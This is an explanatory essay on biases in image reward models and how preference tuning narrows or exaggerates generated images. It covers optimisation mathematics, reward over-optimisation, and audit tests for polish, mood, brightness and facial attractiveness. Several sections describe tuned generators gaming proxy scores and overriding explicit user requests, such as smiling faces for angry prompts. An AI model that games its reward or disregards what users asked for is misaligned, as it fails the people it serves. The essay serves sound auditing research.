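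This evidence comes from inspecting examples, and some of the scatter has a more ordinary cause. Contests with a set theme produced more disagreement than open ones, probably because voters differed on whether an entry fitted the theme. Still, a predictor trained on average ratings learns to favour a photograph that everybody rates 6 over one that half of voters rate 9 and half rate 2, which averages 5.5.

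Scores for art are at least consistent with this. Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 4,968 abstract paintings, and all scored below 6. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images get 10 to 15. But both models were trained mostly on other kinds of pictures, so unfamiliarity could also explain the low scores.

HPSv3's 95% confidence filter goes further than averaging because it removes disputed pairs. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair. If confidence means the share of annotators who agree, a pair with nine annotators survives only when all nine choose the same picture. Ma and colleagues also mention a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset.

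The preference for curved objects is mild, with a win rate of about 59%. If a pair differed only in curvature, nine independent annotators would agree unanimously less than 1% of the time, and in 96% of those cases they would choose the curved version. The filter therefore makes a mild majority look nearly unanimous. It exaggerates other preferences in the same way, so a developer could partly compensate by optimising less strongly, but that would not restore the pairs on which people disagreed.

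Ma and colleagues did not apply the filter to the choices of Midjourney users. HPSv3 estimates both an average and a spread for each score, which helps it learn from doubtful labels. But their image-refinement method simply keeps the picture with the highest score.

The instructions given to raters also affect the results. The other half of Leder's participants were asked to rate the pictures as people in general would. In this group, the share attributed to private taste was 68% rather than 74% for paintings, and 27% rather than 36% for faces. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. Annotators who try to guess what people in general think of abstract art may therefore produce a ranking that doesn't match what people like.

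### A painting designed by poll

The Russian-born artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid once used a poll to find Americans' average taste in art. A polling firm telephoned 1,001 adults in December 1993, according to the Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*. In the *List of USA Survey Results*, 44% named blue as their favourite colour, 88% preferred outdoor scenes to indoor ones, 64% leaned towards traditional styles, 60% wanted paintings to look realistic, and 66% favoured soft curves over sharp angles.

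The artists then painted what the majority had asked for. *Poll Stars* describes a tranquil, mostly blue lake landscape that includes George Washington, with people relaxing in the foreground. Autumn was the most popular season at 33%, followed by spring at 26%. One of the American paintings has both autumn and spring foliage, according to Publishers Weekly's *Painting by Numbers*.

Nobody had asked for that combination. If people's answers to the five questions were unrelated, only about 10% would have given the popular answer to all five. A reward model is less crude because it scores whole pictures and can learn that some features don't belong together, but it still combines the choices of people who wanted different pictures.

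Melamid had planned separate paintings for different income groups, but told *The Nation* (1994) that every group wanted the same landscape. He blamed the poll for the dull result and thought people might need to see possibilities before they could say what they wanted. Gill reports in *Artist Web Projects Spotlight* that polls in other countries gave similar answers, though the Dutch favoured abstraction. The project illustrates the problem but doesn't test it, because the artists decided how to combine the answers.

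### How the push changes probabilities

Whatever survives averaging becomes the reward. A developer who uses a KL penalty looks for output probabilities p(x) that maximise the average of

r(x) − β log[p(x) / p_base(x)]

where r(x) is the reward for output x. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. Since r(x) equals β log e^(r(x)/β), the expression can also take the form

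−β log[p(x) / (p_base(x) e^(r(x)/β))]

Apart from a constant, its average is −β times the KL divergence between p and a distribution proportional to p_base(x) e^(r(x)/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best solution is therefore

p_tuned(x) = p_base(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training only approximates this solution, but the formula gives the direction and rough size of the change.

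For any two outputs, tuning multiplies the base model's odds of producing one rather than the other by e raised to the reward difference divided by β. In the Bradley–Terry model, e raised to the reward difference is also the odds that a rater picks the higher-scoring output. So if the base model produces curved and angular lamps equally often, and 59% of raters prefer the curved ones, tuning with a β of 1 produces 59% curved lamps. Lowering β to 0.1 strengthens the optimisation and raises those odds to the tenth power, so the same weak preference produces about 97% curved lamps.

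### Drift and narrowing

Many traits, such as brightness or the amount of detail, vary continuously. If a trait z follows a normal distribution in the base model's outputs, with mean 0 and variance 1, its probability density is proportional to e^(−z²/2).

If liking rises steadily, with r = 0.1z and β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the density by e^(2z). The exponent becomes −z²/2 + 2z, which equals −(z − 2)²/2 plus a constant, so the trait now follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The average output has more of the trait than 98% of the base model's outputs did, but the outputs vary in it as much as before.

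If liking instead peaks at 0.5, with r = −0.1(z − 0.5)², the exponent becomes −z²/2 − 2(z − 0.5)². Completing the square gives a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, so the average moves only slightly while the variance falls by four-fifths.

| β | Rising reward: mean | Rising reward: variance | Peaked reward: mean | Peaked reward: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
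| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Optimising for some preferences shifts the average output, while optimising for a peaked preference, where people like one particular level best, mainly makes outputs more alike. An auditor who compares only averages will miss most of the effect of a peaked preference.

The mean of 10 in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on outputs so rare that the base model would practically never produce them. The constant variance depends on the assumption that the trait is normally distributed. A trait with a ceiling loses variety as it drifts towards that ceiling. For example, if 80% of a base model's portraits show people smiling and smiles earn an extra 0.1 of reward, a β of 0.05 raises the share to about 97%.

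Among the laboratory preferences, facial attractiveness is the clearest candidate for drift, because people largely agree on it and more attractive faces usually score higher. Complexity may narrow towards a moderate level if people like that level most. Contrast may or may not drift, because people's liking levels off once they can see the image easily, but a reward model may have learned only from the range where more contrast increases liking.

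Averaging raters' preferences and then narrowing the outputs can also produce images that are nobody's favourite. Suppose half of raters like a trait best at −1 and the other half at 2, and each group's liking falls off as 0.1 times the squared distance from its favourite. The average of the two curves is −0.1(z − 0.5)² minus a constant, which is the peaked reward in the example. Tuning then concentrates the outputs around 0.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations from everyone's favourite. (A Bradley–Terry score matches this average only approximately, when score differences are small.) Guo and colleagues report a similar complaint from the team behind the image model Flux Krea, who found that averaged preferences led to compromises that satisfied nobody.

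*Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) gives an example of narrowing. Tuning a face generator to raise its LAION aesthetic score increased the average from 5.11 to 5.58. On a map of image features, the tuned model's 1,000 faces clustered around the base model's highest-scoring face. The training objective had no KL penalty, and as β approaches zero the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output. The clustering may therefore reflect the missing penalty more than a strong preference for a narrow range of faces.

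### A liking for the typical

Typicality needs its own calculation because the base model itself largely determines what is typical. Suppose part of the reward is α log p_base(x), so that outputs the base model finds more probable score higher. Ignoring the rest of the reward, the formula gives

p_tuned(x) ∝ p_base(x) × e^((α/β) log p_base(x)) = p_base(x)^(1 + α/β)

With illustrative values of 0.5 for α and 0.1 for β, the exponent is 6. If the base model chooses between two outputs with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the odds are 1.5. Raising them to the sixth power gives 11.4, a split of about 92/8. With three outputs at 50%, 30% and 20%, the most probable rises to 95% and the least probable falls to 0.4%.

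For the normally distributed trait, the variance falls to one-sixth and the mean stays at 0. The typicality preference also limits other changes. At this β, a linear reward with slope 0.1 would move the mean by 1 standard deviation on its own, but by only 0.17 standard deviations when combined with the typicality preference.

The argument assumes that the base model assigns high probability to what people find typical. This is plausible for text, where both reflect common usage, and researchers can estimate α from preference data. The assumption is less plausible for images, because a generator trained on stock photographs may assign higher probability to a studio-lit salad than to the kind people eat.

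### Selecting the best of several outputs

In best-of-n selection, n plays a similar role to β. If the score depends only on one trait and rises steadily with it, the best of 27 outputs has an average trait value of about 2, the same as tuning with a β of 0.05. Unlike that tuning, selection also reduces the trait's variance, to about a quarter. In practice, a score depends on many things. If the trait's correlation with the score is 0.3, the best of 27 has an average trait value of only 0.6 and a variance of 0.93.

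Selection is also limited by what the base model produces. If 1% of its outputs have some feature, the chance that at least one of 64 has it is 47%, so even a score that always favoured the feature couldn't raise its share above 47%. Choosing from four outputs, a more usual number for a commercial image service, would raise it to at most 4%.

Repeated selection can get past this limit. Ma and colleagues generated a batch of images, kept the one with the highest HPSv3 score, blended it with noise and used it as the starting point for the next batch. Over 1,000 prompts, the average score rose from 11.59 in the first round to 12.69 in the second, but was only 12.84 in the fourth and 12.82 in the fifth. The score may have levelled off because the procedure changed the images less in later rounds. The test measured only the score, so it doesn't show whether people's liking followed the same curve.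 When the researchers selected images with PickScore instead, the examples had excessively saturated colours, which looks like drift that went too far.

### When the score keeps rising and liking doesn't

Reward over-optimisation means continuing to raise the predicted rating after people's real liking has stopped rising. A reward model learns from a limited range of outputs, and strong optimisation can push the generator outside that range. Suppose the base model's pictures average 0 on some trait, raters saw few pictures above 2, and liking rose steadily up to there. The reward model may predict that liking keeps rising at the same rate. If real liking peaks at 3 and falls off equally on both sides, a generator whose outputs average 6 pleases people no more than the base model did, though the predicted gain is twice what it was at the peak.

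Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements with text. They used a large reward model as a substitute for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised a text generator against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed the curve

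d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty gave no better result at a given distance from the base model, so it worked much like stopping early.

The substitute rater is the weak point of this design, because people's ratings may start to fall earlier or later than another neural network's. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in quality with direct preference optimisation and related methods, which have no separate reward model. In some runs, quality declined before the generator had gone through its training data once.

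### A taste for exaggeration

People sometimes like an exaggerated version of a thing better than any ordinary one, so going beyond the usual range isn't always a mistake. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, blended photographs of 60 women into an average face and made a second blend from the 15 most attractive. People preferred the second blend. When the researchers exaggerated the shape differences between the two by 50%, people liked the result even more.

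A liking for average faces should make a generator's faces more alike, but a liking for particular departures from the average should exaggerate those departures. Both can happen at once, with most features varying less from face to face while a few become more extreme.

One possible explanation is peak shift, an effect seen in animal learning. Hanson (1959) trained pigeons to peck at light of one wavelength and not at light of a slightly longer one. Afterwards they pecked most at a wavelength shorter than the rewarded one, further from the unrewarded light. Ramachandran and Hirstein (1999), in *The Science of Art*, proposed that much art works in the same way, by exaggerating whatever distinguishes its subject.

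A reward model also learns by distinguishing chosen items from rejected ones. If its score is roughly linear in some feature that separates them, items more extreme than any chosen example will score highest. The model could therefore give exaggerated items higher scores even if no rater prefers them, so a generator's tendency to produce oversized eyes doesn't prove that people want them.

People, however, reject extremes. Perrett and his colleagues tested a 50% exaggeration, which gives no reason to expect that 500% would look better still. A rater would immediately see that such a face was grotesque, but a reward model can learn this only from examples, and its training data may contain none. An auditor can make a series of increasingly exaggerated faces, score them with the reward model, and have people rate the same series. If the scores and ratings diverge only beyond the range covered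 by the preference data, the human taste is real but the reward model has extended it too far.

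## Testing image reward models for polish, brightness and cheerful mood

Sharpness, brightness, colour and mood are good traits to test first because an auditor can change them without changing a picture's subject. A reward model's preferences about these traits matter most when a user wants something unusual, such as a grainy photograph or an angry face. A generator tuned on a score that always favours clean pictures and smiles will be bad at producing either.

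### Running a matched-pair test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model favours sharp pictures. The auditor takes a sharp photograph of a street market and makes a blurred copy. The reward model then scores both pictures twice, once with the plain prompt "a street market" and once with a prompt that asks for the trait, "a blurred photograph of a street market". The four scores give two differences:

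D_plain = r(blurred, plain prompt) − r(sharp, plain prompt)

D_asked = r(blurred, blur prompt) − r(sharp, blur prompt)

A negative D_plain means the model favours sharpness when the prompt doesn't mention it. That is mostly fine, since most people who ask for a picture of a market want to see it clearly. If D_asked is also negative, the model gives the higher score to the picture that doesn't match the request.

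The two differences also help distinguish a bias from a failure to understand the prompt. If D_plain is −4 and D_asked is −1, the request moved the comparison 3 points towards the blurred picture, but the preference for sharpness outweighed it. If D_asked were also −4, the model might not connect the word "blurred" with blurred pictures.

The last step is to repeat the test on the network the developers started from. If CLIP matches the blurred picture to the blur prompt and a reward model trained from CLIP doesn't, the preference training probably caused the change. The models score on different scales, so the auditor should compare how often each one scores the fitting picture higher, over a few hundred pairs.

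A picture's mood is harder to edit than its blur. Mannering and colleagues edited faces with a network that adjusts one attribute at a time, by a random amount in either direction, and correlated the change with the score. If large edits in both directions damage the image, that damage shouldn't produce a steady trend. They also tried four kinds of caption: an empty one, the same one for every face, one naming the edited attribute, and one that a language model wrote for each picture. A preference that appears with all four is unlikely to be caused by the wording.

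Edits can still bias the test. An editing network may make better smiles than frowns because it was trained on more of them, so the reward model may be responding to quality rather than expression. Mannering and colleagues therefore checked their results on unedited photographs, mainly with HPSv3, the only one of their preference models whose training data included real photographs. Edits may also deform parts of a picture without changing its score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models all fail to penalise such structural artefacts. People do notice them, so an auditor comparing scores with human ratings could mistake the effect of a deformed hand for a difference in taste between people and the model.

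An auditor also has to decide which picture fits the prompt, and a program used for this may share the bias being tested. *EditReward* (2025) describes a reward model that gave a vivid edited image 3.8 out of 4, while human experts gave it about 2 because its colours were oversaturated and implausible. An auditor who relied on that model would accept edits like this one.

### Prompts that ask for unwanted qualities

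Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six preference models. They took 300 captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, and had a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrite them. Each new caption specified two to four qualities that people normally don't want, such as poor lighting, missing detail or a negative emotion. The researchers took the descriptions of these qualities from the guidelines VisionReward's annotators had used to mark pictures down.

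Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Qwen judged which picture better fitted the rewritten caption, and Guo and colleagues checked whether each reward model, given the same caption, scored that picture higher. For comparison, they also tested CLIP and a similar network, BLIP, on which ImageReward was built.

| Model | Accuracy at picking the fitting picture | Area under the ROC curve |
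|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

The accuracy column is less decisive than it looks. CLIP's accuracy and its F1 score, a related measure Guo and colleagues also report, together imply that the rough picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, or more. A model that always preferred the rough picture would therefore do about as well as CLIP without using the prompt.

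The second column is less prone to this problem. It gives the probability that a model favors the rough picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is right than in a pair where it is wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. CLIP and BLIP still beat every preference model, and HPSv3 still comes last. But the measure depends on the few pairs in which the rough picture was right, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

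CLIP and BLIP are also the wrong baseline for HPSv3, which was built on Qwen2-VL-7B, according to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The test shows that fairly simple networks can read the captions, so HPSv3 probably can too. It doesn't show that preference training removed an ability Qwen2-VL had. Scoring the same pairs with Qwen2-VL would be a better check.

Qwen both wrote the captions and judged the pictures, which isn't ideal. However, its ratings agreed well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 made the same choice in 85% of pairs, even though its ties counted as votes for the plain picture. If Qwen shared the reward models' bias toward polish, it would sometimes have marked the clean picture as the better fit, and the reward models would look more accurate than they are. If it instead saw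 a requested defect in any picture that looked slightly worse, they would look less accurate. The human check makes a large error in either direction unlikely.

The choice of qualities is harder to defend. One rewritten caption includes rough smudges, broken objects and chaotically warping lines, which few users would want. Guo and colleagues concede that poor clarity might count as a technical flaw but argue that the other qualities are matters of style. Each caption also combines several qualities, and Qwen could add more. The test is good evidence that some reward models override an explicit request for an ugly picture, but it doesn't show which quality is responsible or how often this happens with ordinary requests.

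### Angry, frightened and sad faces

Guo and colleagues separated mood from other differences better. They used Google's generator Nano Banana to make pictures expressing happiness and then edit each one to show anger, fear or sadness. The edits were meant to change nothing else. The prompt described the negative emotion, so the edited picture was always the correct choice.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
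|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

HPSv3 preferred the happy picture in 81% of the pairs whose prompt described anger. However, the correct picture was always an edited one, paired with a happy original, so if HPSv3 penalized damage from editing, it would appear to dislike negative emotion. Damage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because HPSv3 chose correctly more than twice as often for sadness as for anger. Editing some sad pictures into happy ones would separate the two effects.

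Generators can show a similar tendency. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, added each of four emotions to them, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting faces showed the emotion. FLUX Dev scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four. DanceFlux, which was tuned partly on HPSv2.1, scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness.

This is more than the reward model's errors would predict, because HPSv2 picked the angry picture 70% of the time when the prompt called for it. One possible explanation is that few training prompts mention an emotion. Tuning would then mostly reward cheerful faces where the prompt leaves the mood open, and the generator could start producing them even when the prompt specifies another mood. Guo and colleagues saw the failure when a prompt named the emotion only once among neutral details, which fits this explanation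 but doesn't establish it.

### Rough photographs and paintings

The pictures in these tests came from AI systems, which may be poor at producing deliberate roughness. Guo and colleagues therefore searched the AVA contest photographs for intentional blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, and kept 2,928 after a language model had checked them. The language model also wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included the rough style and one that left it out. A generator, Z-Image Turbo, made a clean picture from the caption without the style, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption with it. The photograph should have scored higher because that caption described its style, but the clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

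The contest photographs and AI images differ in much more than grain. Without a similar comparison for ordinary sharp photographs, it is impossible to tell how much of the 5.90 is a penalty for roughness. The differences between categories are more informative because every category compares photographs with AI images. The gap was 13.2 points for analogue degradation (roughly, the flaws of old film) and about 8 each for intentional blur and extreme exposure.

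Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 paintings. The average was 5.86, which would rank tenth out of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators, though the leaderboard's images came from different prompts. Poor captions don't explain the low scores, because BLIP's average match score for the paintings and their captions was 0.996 and fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions. But limited training on paintings could explain the scores about as well as a bias against them.

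### What tuned generators do with the same requests

The 300 rewritten captions also show how tuning changes a generator. Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score each generator's pictures against the original caption, so a generator that followed a request for roughness should have scored much lower than it did on the plain request.

| Generator | Tuned on | Plain request | Rough request | Change |
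|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | Not stated | 12.2 | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and match with the prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting version | 11.7 | 6.5 | −5.2 |
| Same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 | −4.9 |
| Same, PickScore version | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | −2.8 |

The most useful comparison is between the three versions of Stable Diffusion. Tuning on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, hardly changed the drop, while tuning on PickScore nearly halved it. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than the tuning itself.

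DanceFlux did worse than the PickScore version. In about 64% of cases, its picture from the rough caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. The PickScore version's success rate didn't fall significantly, so it still moved in the requested direction about as often, but less far. This difference matches the reward models' accuracies, 0.851 for PickScore and 0.565 for HPSv2.1, but two generators with different starting points can't establish a general link.

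One exception is Playground 2.5, an aesthetically tuned relative of SDXL, whose score dropped slightly more than SDXL's (4.2 points against 4.0). Guo and colleagues think this is because SDXL's ordinary pictures already scored poorly, leaving less room to fall. Playground 2.5's success rate was still significantly lower than SDXL's.

### Brightness and colour

Reward models differ more on brightness and colour. Yuan and colleagues tuned two generators that fill in missing parts of an image. For each prompt, they made 16 candidates, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected examples. GPT-4 then rated the tuned generators' pictures. BrushNet averaged 79.2 for brightness and 81.3 for colour when tuned with HPSv2's scores, compared with 73.5 and 70.6 when tuned with PickScore's. For the other generator, FLUX.1 Fill, the differences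 were only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the raters' choices, as auditors should whenever the data are public. They took 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data. In HPSv2's data, the pictures raters preferred scored 1.4 points higher on brightness and 4.1 points higher on colour than the ones they rejected. In PickScore's, the differences were 0.01 and −0.2.

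The evidence for HPSv2 is fairly convincing, since the same preference appears in the raters' choices and in the tuned generators. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that PickScore favours dim, muted pictures is more doubtful. A model trained on the choices of raters with no brightness preference should have none either. The untuned generators weren't rated on the same scale, so tuning with PickScore may have left brightness unchanged. Ma and colleagues also got oversaturated pictures when they selected with PickScore, which counts against a general preference for muted colours.

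The essay *epistemic calibration* suggests that people with untrained eyes pick the brightest image in a comparison, which is why shops display televisions at their most vivid settings. This is an observation about shops, not a study, and the Pick-a-Pic choices suggest that preferring the brightest image isn't a general rule, at least for people judging pictures from their own prompts.

Developers can also train a reward model to depend less on traits such as brightness. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about 5 million votes, with the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation randomly changed. Results for HPSv2 may therefore not apply well to newer models.

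### Krea's account of the "AI look"

People who use image generators often complain of an "AI look": waxy skin, blurred backgrounds, and a bright, shiny finish. When Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, released the model FLUX.1 Krea in July 2025, it partly blamed this look on filtering training data with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Its team found that the predictor favoured women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Krea also blamed the mixing of many people's tastes, which, as *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises it, produces simple symmetric compositions and softened textures.

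Krea still holds this view, complaining in a 2026 post that most image models return something "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues add that aesthetic filters may reject a deliberately blurred picture as poor quality. They also found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images in the training data biased the generator's output. Krea sells an alternative to the AI look, so its diagnosis needs outside support. Guo and colleagues provide some, having found that HPSv3 gave low scores to deliberately blurred photographs. These scores are compatible with a liking for blurred backgrounds if raters want the subject to be sharp.

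In their 2026 report, Lee and colleagues found that excessive saturation and texture problems were common in early versions of Krea 2, and that training on a small set of hand-picked images helped to correct them. This was before the preference and reinforcement learning stages, so a reward model can't have caused the saturation. An auditor who looked only at finished generators could easily have blamed a reward model for it.

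### How well the laboratory preferences fit

HPSv3 gives low scores to blur and degraded film, which is the direction that laboratory work on clarity predicts. But a grainy photograph is usually still easy to recognise, so the low scores more likely come from raters treating sharpness as a mark of quality than from fluency. Blurred backgrounds fit the fluency theory better, since they make the subject stand out.

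The simple symmetric compositions Krea describes resemble the human preference for symmetry, but they don't show whether a reward model has learned the exception for landscapes. HPSv2's higher scores for intricate pictures could match the part of the complexity curve where people's liking rises. But when HPSv2 was the reward model, BrushNet's pictures became so intricate that Yuan and colleagues thought they departed from human taste, so the score may not fall for cluttered pictures as people's liking does. The low scores for paintings could reflect a preference for typical and unambiguous pictures, though the doubt about unfamiliarity still applies.

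Nothing on the laboratory list predicts a liking for brightness itself or for unnaturally vivid colours. *EditReward* attributes the vivid edits to a bias inherited from pre-training, and the experts' low rating of them suggests that the experts' taste wasn't the cause.

Cheerful mood doesn't belong on the list either. An angry face can be as easy to recognise as a happy one, so fluency doesn't explain the preference. Raters may choose pictures of pleasant things, or happy faces may look more attractive to them. Comparing the moods of chosen and rejected pictures in the preference data, as Yuan and colleagues did for brightness, would show whether the raters preferred cheerful pictures at all.

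### Pleasing most people by default

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general preferences until the user specifies something else. Developers could defend this default because someone who types "a street market" hasn't mentioned blur, and a clear, pleasant picture is a good guess at what they want. Guo and colleagues object when the system still favours general preferences after that, and the default doesn't justify giving a smiling face to a user who asked for an angry one.

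Nano Banana's results count against a stronger version of the reply, that a generator must follow instructions less closely to make good ordinary pictures. Its ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, about the same as FLUX Dev's 12.2, yet its score fell by 9.4 points when the caption specified roughness, compared with 3.2 for FLUX Dev. Avoiding the polished look needn't make a generator unpopular either. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro], although the developer is describing its own product.

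Some developers now use separate rewards for following the prompt. The preference model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt, so the training adds one score for requested content and another for unwanted additions. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt-matching reward that caps the score of any picture failing the most important requirements, plus an aesthetic reward.

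This makes the default more defensible but doesn't guarantee that explicit requests will override it. Suppose a user asks for a blurred picture. A sharp picture that meets every other requirement loses 1 point for the missing blur, but if the aesthetic reward gives it 2 points more than the blurred one, it still scores 1 point higher overall. An auditor should therefore calculate D_asked from the combined reward that the generator is trained on, using the developer's weights.

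## Testing image reward models for preferred faces, bodies and skin colour

Of the aesthetic preferences found in laboratory studies, the preference for attractive faces is the most likely to carry over unchanged into a reward model. An auditor can trace it from the raters to the generated images, as Mannering and colleagues did by testing raters, a simulated leaderboard, several reward models and tuned generators in turn. Other audits have examined how similar optimisation affects the bodies, gender and skin colour of the people depicted, and their results don't all agree.

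### Raters who thought every face was artificial

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept 47 after exclusions. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Participants also rated each face's attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity from 0 to 100.

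The useful comparison is between the two real photographs, since neither can contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the person they found more attractive, whether they ranked by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006) or by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018). The effect was weaker with the fidelity wording (p = 0.028).

Only the fidelity result is clearly an error. Ranking the better-looking face first makes sense when the question is about aesthetic preference, but attractiveness shouldn't affect a judgement of fidelity. Psychologists call this kind of influence the attractiveness halo effect. In its best-known form, people assume that good-looking strangers are also happier or more successful. In a study closer to the rating task, Makowski and colleagues asked people to guess which faces were AI-generated and found that they more often took attractive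 ones for real.

One weakness of the study is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have given a face a high rating because they had just ranked it highly. Another is that good lighting can make both a person and a photograph look better. None of the real photographs were labelled "blurry", but that rules out only the crudest difference in quality. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the result, because familiar faces were not significantly more likely to rank highly.

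### What the preference could do to a leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as LMArena show users two images and ask which they prefer. They turn the answers into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((E_A − E_B)/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between real and AI-generated faces. From each set of four, they took the less attractive photograph (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and the more attractive AI face (67.9). Over 10,000 simulations, the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the researchers instead used the more attractive photograph (63.5) and the less attractive AI face (53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52%.

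The second lead is smaller partly because the gap in attractiveness was smaller, 10 points rather than 34. When the researchers varied the gap, the photographs' rating generally rose with their relative attractiveness. But they chose the pairs to create a contrast, and they present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measurement of any existing one. On a real leaderboard, a generator could gain from prettier faces only on prompts that involve people.

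### How reward models score edited faces

Mannering and colleagues edited the faces in 100 celebrity photographs, changing each of 40 attributes four times per photograph to make 16,000 images. The table shows how closely edit strength correlated with the scores for the caption "a photo of a face".

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest other correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
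| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing a necklace −0.34 |

A correlation of 0.68 means the strength of the edit accounts for about 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores for those images. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores for every model in the table except ImageReward. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP, so preference training probably added this correlation to the models built on CLIP. Three of the models also gave clearly lower scores to fuller faces, which is the closest this test comes to measuring a preference about bodies.

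ImageReward's annotators had to score fidelity before ranking, so its lower correlation fits the finding that wording about fidelity weakens the raters' preference. But ImageReward is only one model, and it also differs from the others in its starting network and training images. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture, ImageReward's correlation disappeared, while the other models' correlations generally shrank.

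The bias also appears in unedited photographs, where HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in each of two collections. The researchers then predicted the scores from all 40 labels, using a regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors as it increases. Attractiveness lasted longest, dropping out when the penalty reached 0.63. The next two to last longest, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25.

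The correlations were often weaker in ordinary AI output. Across five generators and the four reward models with the strongest bias, they ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in scores. An effect of this size can matter when a generator is strongly optimised for these scores, even though it may matter little to someone choosing between two images.

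### From scores to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues used noise optimisation to raise PixArt-α's "unattractive" faces from 0.15 to 0.87. They also ran the same optimisation for 50 steps with three prompts, which asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Predicted attractiveness rose with all three, and almost all the final faces looked very attractive.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) designed *ReNO* for generators that produce an image in a single step. Calculating how to change the noise is much less stable when the generator takes many steps. To limit over-optimisation, they recommend combining several reward models and stopping early. Mannering and colleagues used only HPSv2.1, so their result shows what happens when images are optimised for that model alone. A typical ReNO user might see less of the effect.

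The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned two multi-step generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. Average attractiveness trended upwards in both over three rounds of training, so the effect isn't limited to one-step generators. The faces also varied less in attractiveness, partly because many were approaching the top of the scale.

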